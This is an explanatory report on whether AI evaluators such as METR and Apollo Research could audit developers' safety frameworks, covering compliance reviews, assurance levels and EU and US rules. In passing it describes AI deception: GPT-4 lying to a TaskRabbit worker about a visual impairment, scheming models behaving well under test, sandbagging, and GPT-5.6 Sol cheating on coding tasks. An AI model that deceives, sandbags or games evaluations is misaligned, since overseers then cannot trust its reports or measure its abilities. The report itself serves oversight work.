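# Specialist AI Evaluators as Auditors of Developers' Safety Frameworks

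## What are safety frameworks, and who are the specialist evaluators?

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it watches for in its models, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023, according to AISafety.info's *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?*, and other developers followed with their own under various names, such as the Preparedness Framework from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Over roughly the same years, a handful of outside organisations made testing advanced models their main work. The best known of these specialist evaluators are METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023. Most of their work so far has been testing models, which is a different job from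 checking on the companies that make them.

### What a framework contains

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a framework in which a developer works out how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections. The developer then names the conditions under which releasing a model or building a stronger one would be too dangerous until those protections improve.

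METR wanted five things in a good framework. The developer should set limits, meaning specific observations about a model's capabilities that would show that continuing may be unsafe. It should describe the protections it needs to contain the risk, and have evaluation procedures that catch warning signs promptly. It should say whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes a limit and it cannot quickly improve its protections to match. Finally, it should be accountable, which includes giving stakeholders a way to check whether it is keeping its commitments.

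METR gives a hypothetical example of how the parts fit together. Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. The developer would have to prevent any user from getting that help. It would also need security strong enough to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief could run the model without the developer's restrictions. If the developer could not prevent the misuse, it would have to keep everyone, including its own staff, from using the model. If it could not protect the weights, it would have to secure them as well as it could and stop developing further models with that capability until its security improved.

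METR also suggested that a developer might include an escape clause in its framework. The clause would apply if the developer thought other companies' progress posed an unacceptable risk and had exhausted every other remedy, including pressing hard for regulation. It could then continue past its own limit in some circumstances, provided it told its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its work was no longer safe. A company with such a clause could therefore exceed its limit and still comply with its framework, so anyone checking compliance would need to know whether it had made these disclosures.

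### Why the text is not enough

Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research and development is one such commitment. It responds to the worry that AI will do more and more of the work of building the next AI, so that progress outpaces anyone's ability to make it safe. METR's 2023 post had already listed the automation of AI research among the capabilities that would require protections far beyond those available at the time. A threshold like this is meaningful only if the company measures the acceleration carefully and discloses when it has crossed the threshold.

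In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, which is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its models pose. In the public version, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had already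 crossed its early warning threshold.

A member of the public who had read both the framework and the published report could not have got that far. They had only the company's word that it was under two, and could not see how close it was or how unsure the company's own staff were. Such secrecy isn't always a sign of bad faith. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some of its safety evidence could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. But even when the reasons are good, readers still can't check the company's claim.

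Full access to the evidence would not have settled the matter either, because Anthropic had all the figures and still could not say with confidence whether it was above or below two. A commitment can be hard to check because the evidence is private or because nobody has a precise way of measuring what it depends on.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

A *model evaluation* tests what a model can do (its capabilities) or what it tends to do (its propensities). In a famous early example, recounted in TIME's *Beth Barnes*, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker wondered whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a visual impairment. Evaluations have since become much broader. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams tested how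 long GPT-5 could work unaided, whether it deceived or evaded oversight, and how well it could plan laboratory work and hack. OpenAI treats this work as a supplement to the tests it runs under its own framework.

In a *process audit*, an auditor examines whether an organisation followed its stated procedures, using records, interviews and their own checks. In this report, a *compliance review* is a process audit whose criteria are the commitments in a developer's safety framework. In METR's bioweapons example, a model evaluation would show whether the model can guide someone through the laboratory work. A compliance reviewer would check whether the company ran that evaluation when it had promised to, what it did with the result, and whether it held the model back if the protections weren't ready.

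*Assurance* is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion gives to people who cannot see the evidence, such as the public. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) lists false confidence among the dangers of auditing, along with "safety washing", where a company uses the audit to look safer than it is.

### METR

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded in 2021 to work on aligning advanced AI with human values. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to set up the team, then called ARC Evals. The team became an independent nonprofit in December 2023 and took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

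METR, then called ARC Evals, helped to invent safety frameworks. When Anthropic announced its first framework, it thanked ARC Evals for its expertise and credited the team with "originating and spearheading" the broader idea. In a 2023 post, METR wrote that voluntary commitments would probably fail to contain the risks and that frameworks were no substitute for regulation, but it hoped they would serve as practice for later rules, including audits by third parties. METR now reviews risk reports from a company whose framework it helped to shape.

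METR now works on a narrow part of AI safety. It says it studies the most advanced AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history, METR measured what the agents could do. More recently it has also looked at whether they might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice if they did. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen reports on models between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with the developer, and three, all on Chinese models, were done without any company involvement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for this work.

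In 2026 METR began to shift its attention from single models to companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on private information about how each company used and monitored AI internally. The report assessed how much risk there was rather than whether the companies had kept their promises, so it wasn't a compliance review, though such a review would need some of the same evidence.

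### Apollo Research

Apollo has had a narrower focus from the start. When it launched in May 2023, Apollo Research (2023) identified AI deception, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not, as a crucial step in many of the ways AI could go catastrophically wrong. It now tends to use the word "scheming". *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an AI may hide its abilities as well as its aims from the people who are supposed to oversee it. This makes scheming hard to test for, since the model may behave well because it is being tested. In 2024 Apollo showed that leading models were capable of scheming in controlled settings, and in 2025 it worked with OpenAI to test how well OpenAI's training methods reduced scheming.

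Apollo has worked for governments as well as with companies. According to its anniversary report (Apollo Research, 2024), in its first year it built tests for deceptive capabilities under contract to the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, and probed OpenAI's service for customising models before the service was released. It also advised an unnamed AI company on the part of the company's safety framework that dealt with deception. The report also says that fundraising took up much of the leaders' time, and that some of the people Apollo wanted to hire took jobs in industry instead.

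Apollo began as a nonprofit project under a larger charity, Rethink Priorities. On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' interests. The main reason it gave was that demand for its research and evaluations was growing, and it expected to struggle to meet that demand as a nonprofit. It was also setting up a separate team to sell safety products, beginning with tools that monitor AI coding agents. To protect the mission, it reserved one seat on its three-person board for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. It will reserve a second such seat once the board reaches six. The change came later than Apollo had planned. In a 2023 funding application, *Hire 3 additional AI safety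 research engineers / scientists*, Apollo Research had planned to make it within a year.

### Smaller and newer evaluators

SecureBio is a nonprofit that works on preventing engineered pandemics and tests whether AI models could help someone cause one. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviours such as deception and manipulation, agreed in November 2026 to a six-week pilot inside OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is one of the four evaluators in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, along with Apollo, METR and Transluce.

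### Who called themselves auditors

The two main evaluators started out with opposite views of the word "auditor". Apollo wanted the label, and its launch announcement said that it intended to serve as a "third-party external auditor". Six months later it explained that auditors should come from outside because staff who audit their own company may go easy on colleagues to avoid seeming to slow them down. But Apollo planned to audit mainly models. It described five kinds of audit, including "governance audits", which look at how the institutions around AI are built and whether they make responsible decisions, but its own focus was on deception. By May 2024 it was calling itself an "evaluation organization".

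METR asked people to stop calling it an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a 2024 statement, says that METR had not meant to claim "to have audited anything", including GPT-4 and Claude, the models whose evaluations had made it well known. It describes that early work as research collaborations or informal pilots of what an audit might involve. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of the work, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to report its findings outside the companies. No one had formally agreed that the findings would affect a decision to release a model. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. In OpenAI's case, it could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version released to the public.

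METR refused the title of auditor partly because it wanted to focus on developing the science of evaluation. It thought it could do that without being an auditor, and it said it would be happy to see others take on the testing. But its reasons also imply a fairly demanding standard for auditors. Apollo had used the word to describe a kind of expertise, whereas METR used it to describe a position with enough access to reach a judgement, freedom to report it and some influence on what the company does next. By that standard, even an organisation that is very good at testing models might not be an auditor.

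METR and Apollo Research have since moved closer to auditing. METR's finding about the early warning threshold came from a risk assessment, but it is the kind of finding a compliance review would report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims, and borrows from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. Developers have started to describe evaluators' work this way too. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that outside evaluators working inside the company could verify that it was keeping its safety commitments.

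Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks auditing compliance with safety policies is a valuable role for outsiders but worries that it is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that companies don't yet make structured, standard claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify, and that the science of measuring the risk is young. It is also unclear whether organisations that grew up testing models can find out whether a company does what it committed to in its safety framework, and do it well enough that people who will never see the evidence have good reason to believe their findings.

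## How does auditing a company's process differ from testing its models?

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run new capability tests before every major deployment, and to put safeguards in place before releasing any model that crosses the threshold for helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains very similar commitments. An auditor and an evaluator could each examine these two promises at length and look at almost none of the same evidence.

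### A compliance review, step by step

Before checking anything, the auditor has to turn the company's promises into questions with clear answers. Someone has to decide what makes a deployment "major", and whether a test is "fresh" if the company ran it on a slightly earlier version of the model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of doing this. An auditor can grade each commitment as written, which is cheap and easy for outsiders to follow but leaves a lot to interpretation. The company can instead break its commitments into *controls*, specific measures that an auditor can mark as present or absent. Or it can describe what each process would look like at five levels of maturity and choose the level it needs to reach. Homewood and colleagues think maturity levels probably go beyond what a compliance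 review needs, since only one level corresponds to compliance.

Controls suit the example best. The company might keep a register of every deployment that explains why each one was classed as major or minor. It might require a named manager to sign the test report before release, and record which version of the model its staff tested and which version they released. The company, or a firm it hires, would choose these controls before the review begins, so the auditor needs to ask whether they are enough to ensure the company keeps its promise. Otherwise, the company could pass by choosing easy ones.

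Some commitments are too loose to check. Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, so Anthropic could ignore every outside expert and still comply. Homewood and colleagues, who quote this line, suggest that companies state the conditions under which they will consult outside experts. Until companies do, an auditor may have to report that they can't tell whether the company complied.

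Next the auditor gathers evidence, which Homewood and colleagues sort into four kinds:

- **Structural** evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how the company means to govern itself. In the example, it would tell the auditor who has the authority to approve a release.
- **Procedural** evidence includes process documents, internal reports and approval emails. An email might show that the right manager approved the release on 3 May.
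- **Operational** evidence comes from interviews, meetings and watching people work. An interview might reveal that the manager approved the release without having read the test results.
- **Technical** evidence includes system logs, test results and the model itself. The logs might show that the tests finished on 5 May.

An auditor who saw only the chart and the email would think all was well. More revealing evidence is also more sensitive, and employees don't always speak freely, since they may fear retaliation or breaking a confidentiality agreement. Some may also move awkward conversations to places the auditor can't see. Private interviews, anonymous surveys and checking what people say against the records all help.

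Auditors rarely have time to check everything, so they sample. Under the approach based on controls, they test a random selection for each objective. In the example, the auditor might also pick ten of the year's forty deployments and ask for the file on each. The auditor should choose the deployments, because the company could pick the ones with the tidiest files. The auditor also needs to compare the register with another source, such as product announcements or server logs, because a deployment missing from the register can't appear in the sample.

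A written control may not work in practice. To check whether it does, an auditor can do a *walkthrough*, following one release from start to finish and noting who did what. The auditor might also ask an engineer to try, in a safe copy of the company's systems, to release a model without a signed test report. If the release goes through, the rule depends entirely on people remembering it.

The auditor then grades the findings as pass or fail, on a scale with a middle grade for partial compliance, or with a statement of how confident they are. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own record shows why the choice matters. The company found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, which is a fail on a pass-or-fail scale. Anthropic said the delay had let its teams get better results out of the model, judged that the risk was minimal, and lengthened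 the interval to six months. An auditor could confirm the three-day delay from the records, but would need help to judge whether the extra time had improved the tests.

Finally, the auditor writes a report, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* should state what the audit covered, what it left out and why, how confident the auditor is, and the reasoning behind each conclusion. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, and its objections should be recorded. According to Homewood and colleagues, a company could publish a detailed report, a summary, a bare statement that a review took place, or nothing. A bare statement gives outsiders very little assurance, even if the review was excellent.

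### A model evaluation, step by step

An evaluator starts with a *threat model*, an account of who might use the model to cause harm and how. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, points out that nobody can define a dangerous capability without one. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for example, specifies the attacker, the goal and the point of comparison. A model reaches it if it meaningfully helps someone with a basic technical background create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. Testing whether the model can help a leading virologist invent something new would address a separate, higher threshold.

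The evaluator can't ask novices to build a weapon, so they need substitute tasks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, warns that a test of knowledge about pathogens may measure only general microbiology. A better test would cover the steps that experts consider bottlenecks, such as laboratory protocols. A model could also fail a very hard test and still be dangerous.

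*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do. A model that fails when asked a question once may succeed if it can reason step by step first (chain-of-thought prompting), or if the tester collects many answers and keeps the best (best-of-N). Testers can also give the model tools or train it further. How hard they should try depends on the threat model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends matching the effort to the attacker's skill, and warns that a study with too little time may underestimate what real attackers could achieve. Developers don't always explain how they chose their level of effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 50% on this point because its framework listed elicitation techniques but did not show that they matched what attackers would do.

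A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should either find a method that overcomes sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's actual abilities.

How a test is scored can greatly change its result. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The model often cheated. METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. An auditor could confirm that METR had followed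 its usual rule, but an evaluator is needed to judge whether that rule still produces a meaningful estimate when a model cheats this much. METR was especially uncertain about the result.

In the last step, inference, the evaluator decides what the scores mean outside the test. A low score might mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the test didn't bring that ability out. A developer's safeguards depend on this judgement. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was treating all three models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but that none had reached High in AI self-improvement. It then fitted its safeguards to those conclusions.

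### What each would miss

Here is how the two would divide the promises in the example.

| Part of the promise | The auditor checks | The evaluator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before every major deployment | Whether the register is complete and each test came before the release | Whether the tests measure help with weapons or just knowledge of biology |
| Fresh tests | Whether the company tested the version it released | Whether later changes could have made the model more capable |
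| The threshold | Whether the right people saw the result and applied the written threshold | Whether better elicitation or different scoring would put the model over it |
| Safeguards | Whether staff switched them on before release | Whether a determined user can get around them |

Suppose the company gives an evaluator its new model in March. The evaluator tests it thoroughly and reports that it is below the threshold. The company then trains the model for three more weeks, connects it to software for planning experiments and releases it in April. It runs no new tests, because a manager has classed the changes as minor. Everything in the evaluator's report is true of the March model, but the company has broken its first promise. An auditor would probably discover this just by comparing the version numbers and asking why the manager classed the changes as minor.

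Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, which means drawing a conclusion about a whole company from one part of it. It can happen when the company changes a model's tools or filters after a test, or when evaluators look only at the flagship product. Testing the flagship more carefully would not fix the second problem, because the company may also have research models, early versions for partners and internal tools with wider permissions.

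A more orderly company might test exactly the version it plans to release, a week ahead, and get a result below the threshold. Two managers read and sign the report, and the auditor finds every control working and grades the company compliant. But the testers asked each question only once and didn't let the model reason first. When an evaluator repeats the tests with chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N sampling, the model scores above the threshold, and by then it has been on sale for a month without the required safeguards.

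Whether this company broke its second promise depends on the framework's wording. If the wording is "if a model passes the threshold", the company probably broke the promise, although nobody there knew. If it is "if our tests show that a model has passed the threshold", the company kept the promise and the public got no protection. The auditor needs to notice which wording applies, but even a careful reader of the framework wouldn't discover that the test was weak.

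Anthropic reported both kinds of problem in its 2024 review. Besides the late evaluations, it found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model was low. It also found that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish a sixfold safety margin mentioned in its policy, and said that no technique it had could predict such a margin with confidence. An auditor could have seen from the documents that the margin hadn't been established, but would have needed an evaluator to explain that it couldn't yet be measured well.

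Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now provides for two outside reviews. One is of the company's risk reports, and its reviewers must have significant experience with evaluations for dangerous capabilities and should know how such evaluations can mislead. Anthropic will also commission a review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures, which will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The orderly company in the example could pass that annual review. Exposing its weak test would require the risk report review, which Anthropic commits to only in certain circumstances.

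### Confirming a result or testing it another way

Evaluators can also check a developer's testing without auditing the company. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes *confirmation*, where outsiders examine the developer's own assessment, from *robustness*, where they test the same safety claims by other methods.

Confirmation can mean rerunning the developer's tests, reviewing their design, or following the whole argument from the evidence to the decision to release. These would give quite different results for the weak test. Someone who reran it with identical prompts would get the same low score and might be wrongly reassured. Someone who reviewed the design would notice the missing techniques but wouldn't know how much they mattered. Someone who followed the whole argument might object that the company had treated a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety, which the Forum lists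 as a common flaw.

An evaluator needs the robustness approach to find out how capable the model really is. They might choose their own tasks and elicitation methods, or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. This can reveal dangers that the developer never thought to test for. But the results depend heavily on the evaluator's skill, and the Forum says that few people combine elicitation skills with deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

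Neither approach replaces a compliance review, and the Forum says its report does not cover auditing or checks of regulatory compliance. Confirmation comes closest, because it can include checking whether the developer's tests met its internal requirements. But a reviewer who works from documents sees how the company meant things to work, and could approve the whole argument for the March model without learning that the company released a different one in April.

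### How much confidence an audit can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels describe confidence in the audit's conclusion rather than how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
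| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly testing one system from outside, with some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months, with partial access to the inner workings of key systems, decision records and interviews across the company | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
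| 3: high | Years, with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word. They would test the March model, read the company's testing policy, and quite possibly miss the April release. At level 2, they would confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, rerun a sample of the company's tests, and read the records of its decisions. They would also attack the model extensively and look for sandbagging, which gives them a good chance of catching the weak test. One of the paper's sample conclusions for this level is that the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests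 and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. That is almost exactly what the example calls for, and an auditor needs to be good at both testing models and auditing processes to reach it honestly.

Level 3 would expose most attempts to keep a release off the register. Level 4 is for a company determined to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to verifying an arms control treaty.

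They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought level 2 would be practical by the middle of the year. They guessed that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They estimate that level 1 would cost $300,000–$600,000, level 2 about $1 million or more, and higher levels several million a year, but call these figures very uncertain. The paper's many authors include staff of METR and Apollo, which could both gain work if developers adopted the scheme. The levels are still useful because they require auditors to state what they haven't ruled out.

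### Who has which skills

Homewood and colleagues, who include a METR employee, compared evaluators with other possible reviewers. They rated evaluators high on AI expertise, medium on managing risk and low on compliance reviews, because evaluators had never done one. They rated the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) low on AI expertise and high on the other two. The ratings date from May 2025, and METR has since reviewed some of Anthropic's risk reports. Through those reviews, METR has gained practice in checking a company's evidence and reasoning, but not necessarily in testing controls.

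Evaluators would bring a lot to a compliance review because they can tell a strong capability test from a weak one, are used to models that cheat, and know how to try to break a safeguard. They are less used to an auditor's standards of evidence. Evaluators know how to put a confidence interval around a score, but an auditor also has to decide how much weight to give a manager's signed statement and what to conclude when a company refuses to hand something over. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditing already has standards for such refusals, and that auditors should count an unjustified refusal against the company.

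Control testing is another gap in evaluators' skills. In the example, an evaluator would naturally start with the model and might never ask whether the deployment register was complete. Auditing also requires careful legal reading, because the whole verdict can depend on words like "major" or "passes". Law firms have more practice at this and at interviewing reluctant employees.

Security may be the hardest of these for an evaluator to learn on the job. OpenAI requires security controls as well as safeguards against misuse when a model reaches the High threshold in biology. Someone who can trick a model into giving dangerous instructions doesn't necessarily know whether a thief could copy its weights. Specialist security firms already assess that kind of risk, though Homewood and colleagues rate them low on AI expertise.

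A conventional auditor has the opposite problem. They can establish that the company ran a test on the right day and the right model, and that the right person read the result, but they may not be able to tell whether the test was any good. If it was bad, the public is no safer for the company having followed its process. The auditor could ask an evaluator for help, and joint teams are one of the options Homewood and colleagues recommend. But an auditor who doesn't know that a model's score can depend on how many times someone asks it the question may not realise they need help.

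The evaluators' gaps look like the easier of the two to fill. Other industries have tested controls and weighed evidence for decades, so evaluators can learn from written standards and hire experienced people. The methods for judging a capability test are much newer, and a scoring rule that worked well enough on earlier models can stop working well on a new one, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol.

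## What do laws and codes require of outside evaluators?

An evaluator deciding whether to learn auditing might first consider which services the law will require companies to buy. European Union rules call for outsiders to test models, while Illinois will call for outsiders to audit companies from 2028. Neither set of rules requires both. They also differ on who may do the work, so an organisation could qualify for one job and not the other.

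### When the EU Code requires outside testing

The EU's AI Act places extra, legally binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models could do serious harm across the European market or to society as a whole. A company can sign a code of practice to help show that it meets those duties. Signing is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In the Code's safety chapter, signatories first commit to writing a safety framework and putting it into practice (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025).

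A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The assessment always covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The signatory adds any others it identifies. It must both test the model and have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test it.

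The duty can apply again after release. The company in the earlier example trained its March model further and gave it new tools before the April release. Under the Code, both changes can call for a new assessment, which the company must finish before it offers the changed model. But this applies only if the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed "materially". The company makes that judgement first, so a manager who classes the changes as minor could still skip the tests.

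The first of two exemptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model the company knows well. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially raise the risk. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos uses Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models as an example. If a company trains them together and can demonstrate that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it can rely on that work for the smaller models when it gives them similar protections.

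This seems a sensible way to save scarce evaluators for the strongest models. But a model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if no outsider ever tested it. The company also runs the comparison itself.

The second exemption applies when a signatory can't find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the European AI Office, the regulator, why the exemption applies. It may still release the model, and the Code doesn't specify how much extra caution is enough, so a company could search, find nobody and change very little.

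### What evaluators should receive

Under the Code, outside evaluators should get the same kind of access to a model as the company's own testers. Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal signals, its written reasoning and a version with as few safeguards as possible. The Code also lists further training among the ways to bring out a model's abilities. These provisions would give METR a stronger case for the access it lacked with GPT-4, such as the ability to train the model further.

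Evaluators should also receive relevant information about the training data, the instructions the company gives the model, and the results of earlier tests. They need enough computing power and engineering help to repeat runs and fix bugs. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. The company may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, because it could learn the test from them and train the model to pass.

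After release, the Code requires a company to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Evaluators can study the most capable released version and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not retaliate against them for their findings if they follow its published disclosure procedure and some basic rules of conduct. It may delay publication by at most 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk.

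The access described so far is to models. An auditor would also want the deployment register and the emails in which managers approved a release, but the rules on evaluators' access mention neither.

### Would METR and Apollo qualify?

Under the Code, an outside evaluator must have significant expertise in the particular risk and experience testing models, appropriate information security, and an agreement to protect any commercial secrets it will see.

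METR and Apollo should both meet the first requirement for loss of control, the risk they mainly work on. Their record is much less relevant to biological weapons, where SecureBio would be a more natural choice. Being well known for one kind of test doesn't qualify an organisation for the others, so a developer will probably need several evaluators to cover all four risks.

The security of both organisations is harder to judge from outside. Developers have trusted them with unreleased models, which is some evidence that their protections are adequate, but the Code doesn't specify a certificate or standard for evaluators to meet. Either organisation could meet the confidentiality requirement more easily, by signing an agreement.

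The evaluator must also be independent. Under the Code's definition, it can have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or the signatory's subsidiaries and associates. The signatory must not control the evaluator's conclusions, and the evaluator should have contractual safeguards and a suitable conflict-of-interest policy.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it uses free tokens, the units in which developers charge for running their models. Tokens for testing a signatory's own model shouldn't count against METR, because the Code requires signatories to give evaluators computing budgets before release and free access afterwards. Tokens for METR's other research are less clear-cut. If METR couldn't afford that research without one developer's gift, the gift would start to look like financial dependence. METR's contract with the AI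 Office doesn't matter, since the definition covers only ties to the signatory.

Apollo's paid work is harder to judge. The Code rules out dependence but allows payment, so a developer could pay Apollo a normal fee for an evaluation. However, the Code sets no limit on how much of an evaluator's income can come from one company. If a developer became one of the largest customers for Apollo's safety products, Apollo would have a reason to avoid upsetting that developer in an evaluation, even an unpaid one. Separating the product and evaluation teams might help, but both would still have an interest in keeping the customer.

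The signatory first chooses the evaluator, then explains the choice to the AI Office in terms of the three qualifications. Some people have proposed accrediting evaluators in advance, but the Code doesn't require it.

### Who checks the framework?

The signatory must assess its own adherence to its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that it isn't following the framework or that the framework is no longer adequate. The assessment must list and explain any instances of non-adherence and, where they could recur, include a plan to fix the problem. This is close to the compliance review described earlier, except that the company does it.

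The Code mentions outside auditors but makes their use conditional. A signatory must arrange for its board, or another independent body, to receive "internal and, as appropriate, external assurance" that its risk management is adequate. The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so the choice isn't left entirely to the company. The AI Office could argue that a company with especially dangerous models needs an outside audit. But the company could answer that its internal auditors are enough, and the same passage refers to outside auditors only "if available". The Code also calls for independent security reviews only where the company's own expertise is inadequate.

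The Code therefore requires outside testing of models, with exemptions, but does not require an outside audit of whether the company follows its framework. Outside testers would have a good chance of finding the dangerous capability that the orderly company in the previous section missed with its weak test. If a company quietly skipped its own approval procedure, the lapse might go undetected unless the company reported itself or the regulator investigated.

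METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, goes further in its provision for models that more than double the speed of machine-learning researchers' work, or that succeed half the time at projects that take experts at least eight hours. Before using such a model internally, the company would have to write an argument that the model won't sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI progress, and a third party would have to approve the argument. This veto would give the third party more power than most auditors have, though METR offers the provision as an example rather than its ideal policy.

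The regulator can act as an outside check on the whole company. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework and keep records of their main processes and decisions in case it asks for them. An auditor would want much the same records. The underlying duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commission can now request information, obtain access to models and have them recalled. Campos expected the office to start with certain priorities and expand gradually. For now, signatories must be ready for an inspection, though inspections may not happen every year.

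### The American state laws

As of December 2026, American states have emphasized disclosure more, and the White House has its own voluntary agreement with developers.

| Rule | Legal force and date | Outside model tests | Outside audit of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Voluntary route to meeting a binding law; July 2025 | Required, with exemptions | Only "as appropriate" |
| California, SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Company discloses its use of them | Not required |
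| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Company discloses its use of them | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Company discloses its use of them | Required every year |
| White House Accord | Voluntary; 29 September 2026 | No separate deadline | Companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws share a template. Each applies mainly to the largest developers and requires them to publish a framework and report on how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also disclose how much they involved outside evaluators. A developer that involved none could meet this requirement by saying so.

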